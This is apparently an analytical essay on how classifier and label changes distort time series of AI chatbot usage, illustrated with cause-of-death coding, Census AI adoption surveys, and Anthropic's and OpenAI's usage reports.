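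Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) published the preliminary results from about 1.85 million death certificates, 80% of the year's deaths, in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths assigned to it under the new revision by the number under the old one.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 |
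| Heart disease | 0.9858 |
| Cancer | 1.0068 |
| Septicemia | 1.1949 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 |

Deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Most of this fall was an artefact of new coding rules, which made coders much more likely to treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the certificate and record that illness instead. Multiplying the 1998 figure by a ratio of 0.6982 to adjust for this change gives 64,144, which reduces the fall to 0.7%. Without the adjustment, a reader could have attributed some 28,000 fewer deaths to better medical care or a mild winter.

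Counts for broad categories changed less here than counts for narrow ones, and the same should be true in a usage series. Chronic diseases of the lower airways as a group had a ratio of 1.05, while bronchitis, one of those diseases, had a ratio of 0.39. Anderson and colleagues note that a category the revision changed can still have a ratio near 1, because arrivals and departures may cancel out, as most did in the writing example. The ranking of causes also changed. Alzheimer's disease was outside the ten leading causes in 1996 under ICD-9 but eighth under ICD-10, so a ranking of chatbot uses could be just as misleading across a change of classifier.

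The ratio for Alzheimer's disease also went out of date quickly. Almost all of the increase in deaths came from those that ICD-9 had classified as presenile dementia, which rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Deaths that ICD-9 classified as Alzheimer's disease rose much less. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 on 1998 data, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. The classifier effect doubled between spring and autumn for the same reason. In both cases, a group that only the new system counted was growing faster than the rest.

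The old and new tables of causes had different headings, so the Center's statisticians first rebuilt the new headings out of ICD-9 codes. Otherwise the ratios would have reflected the change in headings as well as the change in coding rules. A usage team that has changed its label set similarly needs to find groups of old and new labels that are meant to cover the same conversations.

The other lesson concerns storage. The Center later released a nearly complete file of the 2.3 million deaths so that anyone could calculate ratios for their own categories. Miniño and Anderson report in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that 0.9% of the records lack usable ICD-10 codes, partly because the original input files were lost. An AI company can't release conversations this way, but it could release a table showing how many conversations moved from each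 old label to each new one.

### A broader question about AI

A more recent case is the US Census Bureau's survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", which leaves out much of what an office does with a chatbot. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. The think tank EIG puts the share of firms using AI at 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts it at about 18% by the end of the year.

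The joined series would show adoption rising by more than 7 points in two months, after rising by 3.9 points in the whole of the previous year. At the earlier pace, two months would have added about 0.7 points, so the change in wording probably explains most of the jump. Comparing different months can't show exactly how much, because real growth may also have sped up. Allen reports that a separate survey of individuals found its fastest growth in AI use at work in the quarter to November. If the same firms had answered both questions in the same fortnight, the two causes would be easy to separate.

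The jump also varied a lot between industries. It was 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing, which implies that manufacturing rose from roughly 5% to 12%. Multiplying the old figures by the national ratio of 1.73 would have given about 8% for manufacturing and 39% for professional services, where the actual figure was 33%. Adding the national difference of 7.3 points would have worked well for manufacturing but given only 30% for professional services. A company that publishes usage by country or occupation should expect the same problem and measure the classifier effect separately for each large group.

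The wording of the question affects even conclusions about which firms use AI. Firms in the three smallest size groups that Allen compared had similar adoption rates under the old question, but the new question showed a stronger link between size and adoption. The new series then changed fairly little, ranging from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Analysts who start in November have a consistent but short series.

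### Correcting each period with human labels

A team can avoid linking if people label a random sample in every period. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trustworthy labels with a large number of machine labels. For a share, the formula is short, and survey statisticians have long used a version of it:

corrected share = classifier's share in the full sample − classifier's average error in the human-labelled sample

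In autumn, the new classifier labels 37% of a million conversations as writing. People then read a random sample of 1,000 of the million and find that 350 are writing. The classifier labelled 380 of the same 1,000 as writing, so its share is 3 points too high, and the corrected share is 37% − 3% = 34%.

Correcting the classifier's share with human labels gives a more precise estimate than using the labels alone. If people place 350 of 1,000 conversations in a category, the estimated share has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the classifier wrongly included 60 of the 1,000 and missed 30, the corrected share has a standard error of 0.94 points. It is smaller because the team only has to estimate the classifier's errors, which vary less than the labels. The team would need about 2,550 human labels to get the same precision without the classifier.

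If the classifier is poor, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one based on the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the classifier's labels by a weight, λ, in both the full sample and the human-labelled one. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as using the human labels alone. Here the best value is about 0.8, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.89.

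This method can replace linking because it estimates the same quantity in every period, the share of conversations that people would label as writing. The old classifier gave 30% in spring. Suppose its share was 1 point too low on the 1,000 conversations that people labelled. The corrected spring share is then 31%, and the rise to 34% is 3 points, even though a different classifier produced each figure. The team never has to run the old classifier again. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction with old error rates, the method doesn't need recall to stay constant, because it measures the errors afresh each time.

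This method only works if the human-labelled conversations are a random sample of the ones the series describes, so donated conversations won't do. People also have to apply the same definition of writing throughout, so the team should keep checking its labellers for drift. The team mustn't use the same labels to improve the prompt, because a prompt tuned on those 1,000 conversations will make fewer errors on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The team can't use the method if privacy rules prevent people from reading the conversations.

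The corrected estimates are also imprecise. The rise of 3 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Reducing the standard error of one period's corrected share to the overlap run's 0.34 points would take around 7,500 human labels, and every period would need its own. A team planning such a sample can use the R package that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). That much labeling may be reasonable for a handful of broad categories. For thousands of O*NET tasks, an overlap run is the only practical choice, because most tasks would appear in the human sample at most once.

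Many teams will want both an overlap run and a modest sample of human labels. The overlap run measures precisely how far the two classifiers differ, and the human sample shows which is closer to what people would say. Older editions without human labels still need to be linked to the newer ones.

### Publishing both series and ending the old one

In the edition where the classifier changes, the company should publish both classifiers' results for the same conversations. The chart should have two separate lines, with the old one ending or continuing at 33% and the new one starting at 37%, or at 32% in spring if there is a backcast. A single line from 30% to 37% would be wrong even with a footnote, because people copy charts without their footnotes. The text can say that writing rose by 3 points on the old basis and 5 on the new, and it should mention the 7-point difference between 30% and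 37% only to explain it.

The data file should have a column naming the classifier that produced each value, because software that compares releases automatically can't read a warning in a PDF. The software could then be set to block subtraction between values from different classifiers. Converted values should go in a separate column, marked as estimates, with the linking method and the standard error.

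In its *Guidelines on communication of major statistical revisions* (2007), the CMFB, a committee that advises the EU on financial and economic statistics, asks agencies to give users the reasons for a major revision, a broad estimate of its impact on the main figures, and a clear account of any breaks in the series. If related figures will change later, agencies should also give users the timetable. For a usage classifier, the impact would be the effect on each large category and the percentage of labels that changed.

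Statistical offices disagree about who should convert the older figures. Publishing only the effect at the time of the change is safe, as van den Brakel and colleagues explain, because the office doesn't have to assume that the effect was constant. But then every user who wants a continuous series has to build one, knowing less about the data than the office does. The gap in knowledge is even wider for an AI company, because outsiders can't see the conversations. It therefore makes sense for the company to publish converted figures for the periods in which it has measured the effect and to leave earlier periods on the old basis.

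Publishing the same data under two sets of labels can also reveal numbers that the company meant to suppress. If an old label covers 60 conversations and a new label covers 57 of those and nothing else, a reader can subtract to find that exactly 3 fell outside the new label, well below the 15 that Handa and colleagues required. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, discusses this risk in its guidance on the new classification of industries. The privacy check therefore has to cover both tables together.

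How long to keep running the old series depends on what the overlap runs show. For that industry classification, the European Commission requires business registers to carry both codes for at least the reference year 2025. A year is also a sensible minimum for chatbots, because coursework and tax questions are seasonal, and the classifier effect may be too. If the effect stays close to 4 points throughout the year, a link will describe it well and the team can stop running the old series. If it keeps growing, any link will soon be out of date, and readers who depend on the old basis have a good reason to ask for a longer overlap. But a growing gap may equally mean that the old classifier is missing more each period, which a human-labelled sample would show.

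Statistics Netherlands redesigned its labour force survey in 2010, knowing that it would do so again in 2012. The first redesign raised estimated unemployment by 55,000 people and the second lowered it by 2,000. To spare users a second break in the series, the office adjusted its published figures to the old level until 2012 and then moved the whole series to the new level at once. A company that plans to replace its model in spring and its label set in autumn could do the same.

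Continuing the old series takes little computing time if the old model is still available. The team can run both classifiers on a sample of 10,000 conversations per period, measure the difference between the new and old classifiers' shares, and subtract it from the new classifier's share for the full million. The standard error is then 0.34 points, compared with 0.47 if the team used only the old classifier's share for the sample. A stored open-weight model that classifies two conversations a second would finish the sample in less than an hour and a half.

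The company should choose the last edition of the old series before seeing that period's results and announce it at least one edition ahead, for the same reason that it should fix the date of an update in advance. The last edition may have to come sooner if the old classifier runs on a hosted model that is being retired. Before the model is retired, the team should make one more carry-forward run on the most recent conversations it has, because readers will use the last measured effect to convert all later results.

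## What Anthropic did across its Economic Index reports

Anthropic published six editions of its Economic Index between February 2025 and June 2026. Over that time it kept most of its labels, often replaced the classifying model, and added new classifiers beside the old ones. In September 2025, after changing the model, it published a carry-forward run. When it changed the model again for the next edition, it mentioned the change in a footnote and gave no figure for the effect.

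| Edition | Conversations from | Classifying model | Changes to labels or coverage | Overlap run | How readers learn of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku for the occupational screen | First edition | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| March 2025 | February, March 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | Data release includes clusters | None mentioned in the September edition's comparison | Footnote in the September edition |
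| September 2025 | August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Adds countries and business customers | August conversations rerun with Sonnet 3.7 | Footnote with both results |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Adds nine classifiers | None in the chapter that compares editions | Footnote without a figure |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | No name in main text or footnotes | Newer occupation codes | None in main text or footnotes | Footnote on the codes |
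| June 2026 | Spring 2026, including April and May | No name in main text | Continuous sampling, output classifier, separate results by product | None in main text | List at the start, further changes in an appendix |

Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 after the first edition, so a different model must have assigned that edition's labels. The labeling model has therefore changed at least three times, once at each of the second, third and fourth editions.

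The labels have changed much less. Anthropic has kept using O*NET tasks and the same five patterns of collaboration, and it publishes clusters of requests alongside them. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the data release, already included cluster-level data for the March 2025 edition.

### The August 2025 conversations under two models

Two of the five patterns, directive use and feedback loops, count as automation. In directive use, a person hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the person also reports back to Claude as needed. The other three patterns (task iteration, learning and validation) count as augmentation. In the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues reported that directive use had risen from 27% of conversations in the first edition to 39% in August, and that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time.

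The classifier changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 after the March edition, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this complicates the comparison, so they also ran Sonnet 3.7 on the August conversations. Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45% of them as automation and Sonnet 4 labelled 49%, a classifier effect of 4 percentage points. Directive use still rose significantly under Sonnet 3.7, and they concluded that people really had changed how they used Claude.

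The rerun makes it possible to split the change since March 2025 in the same way as the change in the writing example. Appel and colleagues show the March share of automation only in a chart, so it appears here as *M*:

published change: 49% − M

change in usage: 45% − M

classifier effect: 49% − 45% = 4 points

If M was 41%, the same as the share in the first edition, usage and the classifier would each account for 4 points of an 8-point rise. If M was 43%, usage would account for only 2 points of a 6-point rise, and the classifier for the other 4. In either case, the classifier effect is large enough that it should be reported with the published rise.

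The claim that automation had overtaken augmentation depends on which model labelled the conversations. Sonnet 4 labelled 49% as automation and about 47% as augmentation, and 3.9% matched no pattern. Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45% as automation, so augmentation would still have been ahead unless about a tenth of the conversations matched no pattern. If the unmatched share stayed near 4%, augmentation would have led by about 51% to 45%. Appel and colleagues report that automation overtook augmentation in the main text and give the 45% in a footnote, so someone who reads only the main text will think the finding is firmer than it is.

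The rise in directive use is better supported. Even if the whole classifier effect fell on directive use, Sonnet 3.7 would have given 35% in August instead of 39%, which is still 8 points above the first edition's 27%. But a third classifier produced the 27%, and if it differed from Sonnet 3.7 by as much as Sonnet 4 did, the real rise could be from about 4 to 12 points. Separate Sonnet 3.7 results for the five patterns would have narrowed this range, but Appel and colleagues do not give them.

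Anthropic also found that directive use had risen across a wide range of occupational categories. This shows that the increase did not come from a shift towards work that people delegate more anyway. It is much weaker evidence for ruling out the classifier as the cause, because a model that more readily labels conversations as directive would probably do so in every occupation.

A difference of 4 points between two capable models is unsurprising because many ordinary conversations fall close to the boundary between automation and augmentation. A slight bias toward one label moves all of them in the same direction. In Anthropic's example, a person asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which is a feedback loop and counts as automation. If the person had also rewritten a sentence between the two requests, a model might well have chosen task iteration, which counts as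 augmentation.

The economic conclusions also depend on how much of the rise is real. Appel and colleagues suggest that better models may have expanded the set of tasks people can automate, which would increase the risk of displacement for workers who do those tasks. Or people may have learned to delegate, in which case demand and wages could rise for workers who adapt well. A third possibility they raise is that the user base changed. All three are explanations for the increase, which is 4 points smaller in the rerun.

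### Coding tasks in the same edition

The footnote on the rerun covers automation. Appel and colleagues also compared the shares of individual O*NET tasks across the same change of model, but published no overlap run for those comparisons.

Anthropic found that tasks involving new code had grown from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging and error correction had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. It suggests that more reliable models leave users with less to fix, but the individual tasks behind those totals give some reason to doubt this. O*NET has two versions of the statement about modifying existing software to correct errors. One rose from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, so their combined share fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. Users have no reason to move from one wording to the other, so the classifier is the more likely cause of most of that movement.

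Most of the growth in new code comes from a single statement, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which rose from 1.5% to 4.9%. A request to repair a script could fit under this statement or under debugging, since repairing a script modifies an existing program. If Sonnet 4 assigned such requests to this statement more often than its predecessors did, the figures would show people creating more code and fixing less even if their habits had not changed. Adding the new-code and debugging shares together avoids this problem, and the combined share rose only from 20.2% to 21.9%.

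Anthropic also built the two groups from tasks whose shares had changed by at least 0.2 points. A task that gained or lost conversations only because of the new model could easily qualify, while a coding task whose share stayed level would be left out.

The rise in research tasks is easier to believe, because Anthropic released web search in March 2025 and its Research mode in April, which gives a separate reason to expect growth in these tasks. Searching electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations, and internet and library research from 0.003% to 0.27%. The size of the real increase is uncertain, because the launches and the change of model fell between the same two editions.

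### The reversal in November 2025

Three months later the shares had moved back. Appel and colleagues reported in the January 2026 edition that automation had fallen from 49% to 45%, augmentation had risen 5 points to 52%, and directive use had dropped from 39% to 32%. The classifier had changed again, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and the chapter on changes since the last edition doesn't mention using Sonnet 4 to reclassify the November conversations.

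Anthropic says in a footnote that different models can produce different classifications but that the effects "tend to be modest". The only published measurement of such an effect is 4 points. Automation also fell by 4 points, so a classifier effect of that size could account for the entire fall.

This does not prove that it did. The earlier effect came from a different pair of models, and it went the other way, because the newer model found more automation. Sonnet 4.5 would have to find less than Sonnet 4. Nobody outside the company can tell, since the answer depends on what Sonnet 4 would have made of the November conversations:

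| Automation in November according to Sonnet 4 | Change in usage since August | Classifier effect |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | None | −4 points |
| 47% | −2 points | −2 points |
| 45% | −4 points | None |
| 43% | −6 points | +2 points |

All four rows would have produced the same published figures. In the last row, people moved away from automation faster than the Index shows, and the new classifier hid part of that shift.

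Appel and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the product. Between August and November, Claude gained file creation, a memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let people customise workflows. These may have encouraged people to work with Claude on a task instead of handing it over. The details fit this explanation fairly well. Most of the growth in augmentation came from task iteration, and someone who receives a finished document has something to revise. Feedback loops also grew, from about 10% to 13%, which again means more conversations with several rounds. But a classifier that picked up follow-up messages more often would produce the same pattern.

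The shift occurred across a broad range of occupations, according to the report. As in the previous edition, that is evidence against a change in the mix of tasks and leaves the classifier as a possible cause.

Business traffic offers another partial check, because Anthropic's API customers send requests through their own software and don't use the chat product's new features. If the product changes caused the reversal, automation should have stayed about the same in API traffic. It went from 77% in August to roughly three-quarters in November, which is compatible with both Anthropic's product explanation and a classifier effect. Shares near the top of the range tend to move less, so a classifier effect that lowers 49% to 45% would lower 77% only to about 74% if it changed the odds by the same factor.

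Two other trends reversed in the same edition. The share for arts, design and media had fallen from 10.2% to 8.5% over the first three editions and then rose, mostly because of copyediting and fiction. The share for the sciences had grown from 6.3% to 7.4% on Claude.ai and then dropped, both there and among API customers. Consumers and businesses have little reason to lose interest in scientific tasks in the same three months, but the classifier changed for both samples. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes the case for an overlap run stronger than the reversal in automation does alone.

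Appel and colleagues also doubted the August figure. They wrote that August had overstated the pace and that the underlying trend was still towards automation, since 45% was above the 41% of the first edition. But those two figures are also 4 points apart, and the model changed at least three times between them. The mix of customers had changed too. The first sample covered the Free and Pro plans, and the November sample added Max, a more expensive plan.

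Anthropic could have done a carry-forward run when the edition appeared, because it did not retire Sonnet 4 until June 2026. It keeps the weights, so it could still do one. If it still has the November conversations, rerunning 10,000 of them would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

The geographic results in the same edition don't have this problem. Appel and colleagues found that usage per person had become more even across US states, as the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) fell from 0.37 to 0.32. They calculated this by counting conversations in each state regardless of topic, so a new classifier could not have changed it.

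### More personal use and less coursework in February 2026

Directive use fell by 7 points in the January edition. In the next edition, published in March, Anthropic (2026) reported shifts of the same size in the purpose of conversations. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The purpose labels were only one edition old, and neither the main text nor the footnotes mention a new classifying model.

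Anthropic's dataset description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists this release as an "updated analysis with Opus 4.5/4.6". This doesn't establish that the classifier changed, because the phrase could refer equally to the classifier or to the models people were using. Opus 4.6 came out during the sampling period, and much of the edition is about when users choose Opus.

There is good evidence that a large part of the shift was real. Many students were on winter break in early February, and Anthropic compared countries by their school calendars. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points in countries where term was under way. The same classifier labelled both groups of conversations, so it is unlikely to explain the 7-point difference and could explain at most the 5-point fall they share.

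Other causes could also account for those 5 points. Anthropic reports that growing signups brought in more casual users, and the sample overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which attracted many first-time users. If coursework had started at 19% of conversations in the countries where term was under way, adding conversations with no coursework would have brought it down to 14% only if the total grew by about 36%, which would be fast for three months. The time of year may also explain part of the fall, since early February is near the start of many terms and mid-November is closer to exams.

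A smaller coursework share also automatically raises the other shares. A fall in coursework from 19% to 12% would lift personal use from 35% to 38% even if the balance between personal use and work stayed the same. New users can explain some of the remaining 4 points of the increase. In February, personal conversations made up 44% of use among the newest accounts and 38% among year-old accounts.

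The two samples at least covered the same days of the week, from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so the weekend rise in personal use affected them about equally.

One label change did take place in this edition, and it seems to have turned a clear fall in the series' best-known figure into a slight rise. After months of decline, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 35% in February. According to a footnote, the February figure uses the 2019 version of the codes that assign tasks to occupations, while earlier editions used the 2010 version. Anthropic also says in the main text that the share had decreased by 18% since August, when it was 36.9%, which would put February at about 30%. If Anthropic calculated that decrease with the old codes, the new ones add about 5 points to the February figure. If it recalculated August with the new codes,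 they add about 6 points to the August figure.

This break would take unusually little work to repair. The codes are assigned after Claude has chosen a task, so Anthropic could apply both versions to the stored task labels and publish both shares without running a model again.

Figures can differ within a single edition depending on which conversations are counted. In the January edition, Appel and colleagues give 34% for computing tasks on Claude.ai in one chapter and 36% in the next. For API customers, the figures are 46% and 52%. Education goes from 15% to 16% on Claude.ai, and office work from 13% to 15% in the API. Within each product, the later figures are all higher by similar proportions, which would happen if the second chapter left out conversations without an occupation. Comparisons between editions need the same kind of figure from each, because the 6-point gap in the API data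 is larger than most of the changes that the reports discuss.

The March edition reports differences in the newer measures that are probably too small to interpret. The average education needed to understand a user's prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about 2 minutes, from an average of 3.1 hours. Anthropic gives a p-value below 0.001 for the first and below 0.05 for the second. With a million conversations, tests like these rule out chance in which conversations were sampled, but not a change in how the classifier judges education or time. Appel and colleagues claimed only "directional accuracy" for the measures when they introduced them.

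The evidence for that accuracy came from a small set of Claude.ai conversations in which users had sent feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. For API traffic, the team used internal and synthetic data. The team says neither source is fully representative. Anthropic could still have a researcher label a fresh batch of conversations with feedback for each edition to see whether its classifiers were getting worse on recent conversations, though people who send feedback may have more trouble with their tasks than most.

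The March edition also shows a limit of using a fixed list of tasks. Almost every O*NET task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and Anthropic found far fewer new tasks than in the previous edition. People could still have been finding new uses for Claude, because a use that O*NET doesn't describe still gets one of its labels. The clusters are a better place to look for them.

### The new method in June 2026

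The June 2026 edition still appears to be the latest. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the Index listed its last update as 26 June.

Anthropic changed more of the method in this edition than in any earlier one. It explains that a year earlier most use was conversation between a person and an assistant, while Claude now often works through long tasks in Claude Code and Cowork, so chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do. This change in the structure of conversations is the third cause of missed uses described earlier, and Anthropic responded by changing both the sample and the labels.

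Every earlier edition used a seven-day sample. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled a small part of each day's conversations throughout the period, so it can track usage by the hour. More importantly for the series, readers can now see the effects of holidays, exams and tax deadlines within a single edition. With seven-day samples, readers could see these effects only by comparing editions, which mixed them with the effects of any classifier change. If Anthropic had adopted this method a few months earlier, it could have followed coursework through the winter break and into the new term.

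The new sampling also makes a model change easier to handle, because a team can run the old and new classifiers on the same incoming conversations for a few weeks. Anthropic does not say in the main text whether it plans to do this.

The new output classifier labels what Claude produces, such as an explanation, a report or an app. Explanations made up 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Anthropic added these labels alongside the existing ones for tasks and purposes, the least disruptive way to update. Combining the output and purpose labels shows that more than 80% of the conversations that produced recipes, guidance or creative writing were personal, while 82% of those that produced database queries were for work.

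Outputs describe agent sessions better than the old patterns do. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. The old classifier would probably label most of those Claude Code sessions as directive, as it would a request to translate one paragraph, although the person delegates far more when asking for an article. The five-point autonomy scale from January 2026 was meant to capture this difference. Appel and colleagues used a translation request as their example of high automation with low autonomy.

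Anthropic also began reporting chat and Cowork separately from Claude Code and the API, which keeps readers from mistaking growth in Claude Code for a change within chat. It attributes about two-thirds of Claude Code's 0.37-point lead on the autonomy scale to people delegating more on the same tasks, and a third to a different mix of outputs. Among sessions on Sonnet models, the gap was 0.26 points.

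The new method breaks continuity with the earlier editions. The June edition's figures for personal use, around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, average about 39% over a week if every day counts equally. The 3-point difference from February's 42% can't be read as a fall in personal use, because the June figure combines chat with Cowork, covers a different season and comes from a different sampling method. To connect the two editions, Anthropic could calculate the share for chat alone in a single week of spring, using the old sampling rule.

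The main text also doesn't continue the comparison of automation and augmentation over time. Anthropic still uses the automation share, but to compare groups of users, for instance in a survey of about 9,700 people whose answers it linked to their sessions. Anthropic found that people with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. The choice of classifier affects such comparisons less, because the same one labels everybody. If it overstated every group's automation share by 4 percentage points, the ranking of the groups would not change, but the same error would distort a comparison with a previous edition.

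Anthropic expects more changes of this kind. It writes that accurate classification of Claude's work "will remain a moving target", and gives the example of AI systems exchanging work in ways that people or simple classifiers might not understand. Anthropic's five patterns all describe what a person does in a conversation with Claude. An exchange between two agents involves no such person, so even a perfectly accurate model would have to output "none" or a label that does not apply.

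## What OpenAI, Microsoft and others did

OpenAI's first large study of ChatGPT labelled more than a year of messages without changing the classifier, whereas Anthropic changed the model behind its Index at least three times. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025, picked one message from each and used the same prompts throughout. GPT-5-mini assigned every label except interaction quality, an estimate of whether the user was satisfied, for which they used the larger GPT-5.

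OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and published the paper on 15 September, so it probably labelled the messages between those dates, after the last of them had been sent. The whole study is therefore a kind of backcast, and none of its trends spans a change in the classifier's model, prompt or label set.

The biggest trend is the growth of personal use, with messages unrelated to work rising from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Classification errors could have produced this rise only if work messages had become much harder to recognise during the year. Constant errors would have made the rise look smaller, as in the debugging example. If the classifier always caught 90% of work messages and mislabelled 5% of other messages as work, a measured rise of 20 points would mean a true rise of about 23.5. Chatterji and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt with a third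 option, "uncertain", and got qualitatively similar results.

The researchers also excluded all messages from logged-out users, citing consistency. People could use ChatGPT without logging in from April 2024, but the dataset included those messages only from March 2025. The researchers give no reason for using a single classifier. They may not have considered changing it, since a one-off study has no earlier edition to match.

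A classifier from 2025 should cope fairly well with messages from 2024. Its training data probably covers the products and terms in them, and the forecasting study described earlier found that models lose less accuracy on texts from before their training data than on later ones. The label set fits the earlier months less well. It has three labels for images and other media and only one for programming, even though technical help of all kinds made up 12% of messages in July 2024 and multimedia only 2%. The single programming label doesn't bias the total for programming, but it hides any shift within that total, such as from debugging to writing new code.

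### Agreement with people on WildChat

OpenAI's staff labelled messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and compared their labels with the classifiers'. Three people labelled 149 messages for most questions, and two labelled 100 for O*NET work activities. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, with 95% intervals in brackets.

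| Label | One person and another | Model and the people's most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) |
| Topic, in seven groups | 0.47 | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) |
| O*NET work activity, 332 options | 0.37 | – |
| Interaction quality | 0.20 | 0.14 (0.01–0.27) |

The comparison favours the model, which seems to do better than the people in the first three rows. Taking the most common of three answers removes many individual slips, so almost anyone would agree more with that answer than with one other person. Chatterji and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several labellers. Adding the model to the group raised it from 0.66 to 0.68 for work, from 0.60 to 0.63 for asking, doing or expressing, and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topics, so the model agreed with the people slightly more than they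 agreed with one another.

The people also received a language model's one-sentence summary of the earlier messages. If that model misread a conversation in the same way as the classifier, its summary may have led the people to the same mistake. The O*NET result is also uncertain because the appendix gives agreement between the two people as 0.37 in its table and 0.27 in its text.

For a usage series, the direction of the errors matters more than the overall agreement. The topic classifier chose "seeking information", "technical help" and "self-expression" less often than people did, and "practical guidance", "multimedia" and "other" more often. It most often confused the neighbouring categories of seeking information and practical guidance. Asking for a marathon's qualifying time, for example, counts as seeking information, while asking for a personal training plan counts as practical guidance.

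Such an error can hide a trend even when it stays constant. Chatterji and colleagues found that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of messages in a year while practical guidance stayed at about 29%. Suppose the classifier always put a fifth of the messages seeking information under practical guidance, and made no other errors:

| | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information, measured | 14% | 24% |
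| Seeking information, true | 17.5% | 30% |
| Practical guidance, measured | 29% | 29% |
| Practical guidance, true | 25.5% | 23% |

Practical guidance would have fallen by 2.5 points while appearing flat. The one-fifth figure is invented, but anyone could estimate the real one from a larger set of human labels.

The same errors could affect two findings that Chatterji and colleagues say conflict with other work. They estimated that programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and that relationships, personal reflection, games and role play together made up 2.4%. Programming falls under technical help and the rest under self-expression, and the classifier assigned both categories too rarely on WildChat. The true shares may be somewhat higher, though nothing in the validation suggests that they are several times higher.

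Chatterji and colleagues give no agreement figures by date, and 149 messages would have been too few for that. They would average about 11 a month over the study's 14 months. A team would need around 300 messages from each end of the period to detect a drop in agreement from 80% to 70%.

The results for interaction quality show that a small test set can mislead. OpenAI chose its prompts and models using 46 messages kept separate from the 149. GPT-5 rated interactions as bad more often than people did on the 46, but less often on the 149. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because satisfaction is hard for anyone to infer from text. They also checked it on roughly 60,000 replies that users had rated. After a thumbs-up, it was 9.5 times as likely to choose "good" as "bad", but after a thumbs-down it chose the two about equally often. A quarterly series based on the classifier's ratings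 would miss much of any rise in dissatisfaction.

### What outsiders can repeat

The paper's appendix prints the prompts for work, intent and topic, and an abridged one for O*NET activities, but omits the one for interaction quality. The paper also comes with 100,000 WildChat messages and the labels that OpenAI's classifiers gave them. This dataset is the most useful part for outsiders, who can run the same prompts on another model, compare the labels and measure the classifier effect without access to private conversations. Once OpenAI retires GPT-5-mini, the labels will be the best public record of how that model applied the prompts.

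Repeating the classification exactly is harder because OpenAI names the model but gives no snapshot date. OpenAI also removes personal details from each message before classifying it, with Privacy Filter, an internal tool based on a language model. A new version of that tool could change the text the classifier receives, and so change some labels.

OpenAI's published topic prompt tells the model that "other" should be "pretty rare", so a small residual category is partly the result of that instruction. The examples for the label covering media other than text and images include requests for presentation slides and a mortgage spreadsheet. OpenAI counts this label as multimedia, so multimedia could grow if people ask ChatGPT to make more office files, even if they don't ask for more pictures.

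### Signals, the quarterly series

When OpenAI announced the paper in *How people are using ChatGPT*, it expected the results to change as the product did. In February 2026 it turned the study into a continuing publication called Signals. OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates that would build "a consistent time series", but did not commit to keeping the classifier fixed.

Version 1.0 covers July 2024 to December 2025, with 100,000 messages a month. In its notes to the data, OpenAI states that the prompts are those of the original paper and reprints them. The reprint includes the long list of O*NET activities, which the paper cut to a few examples. In the reprint, the prompt that classifies messages as asking, doing or expressing also ends with an instruction to answer with one word and ignore any commands in the transcript. The paper's version lacks that instruction, so anyone who copied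 it would have run a slightly different classifier.

The model also stayed the same, according to an early version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* that survives as a copy on another site. That version names GPT-5-mini and says the design is intended to support "consistent labeling at scale", which is the closest OpenAI comes to giving a reason for keeping the classifier.

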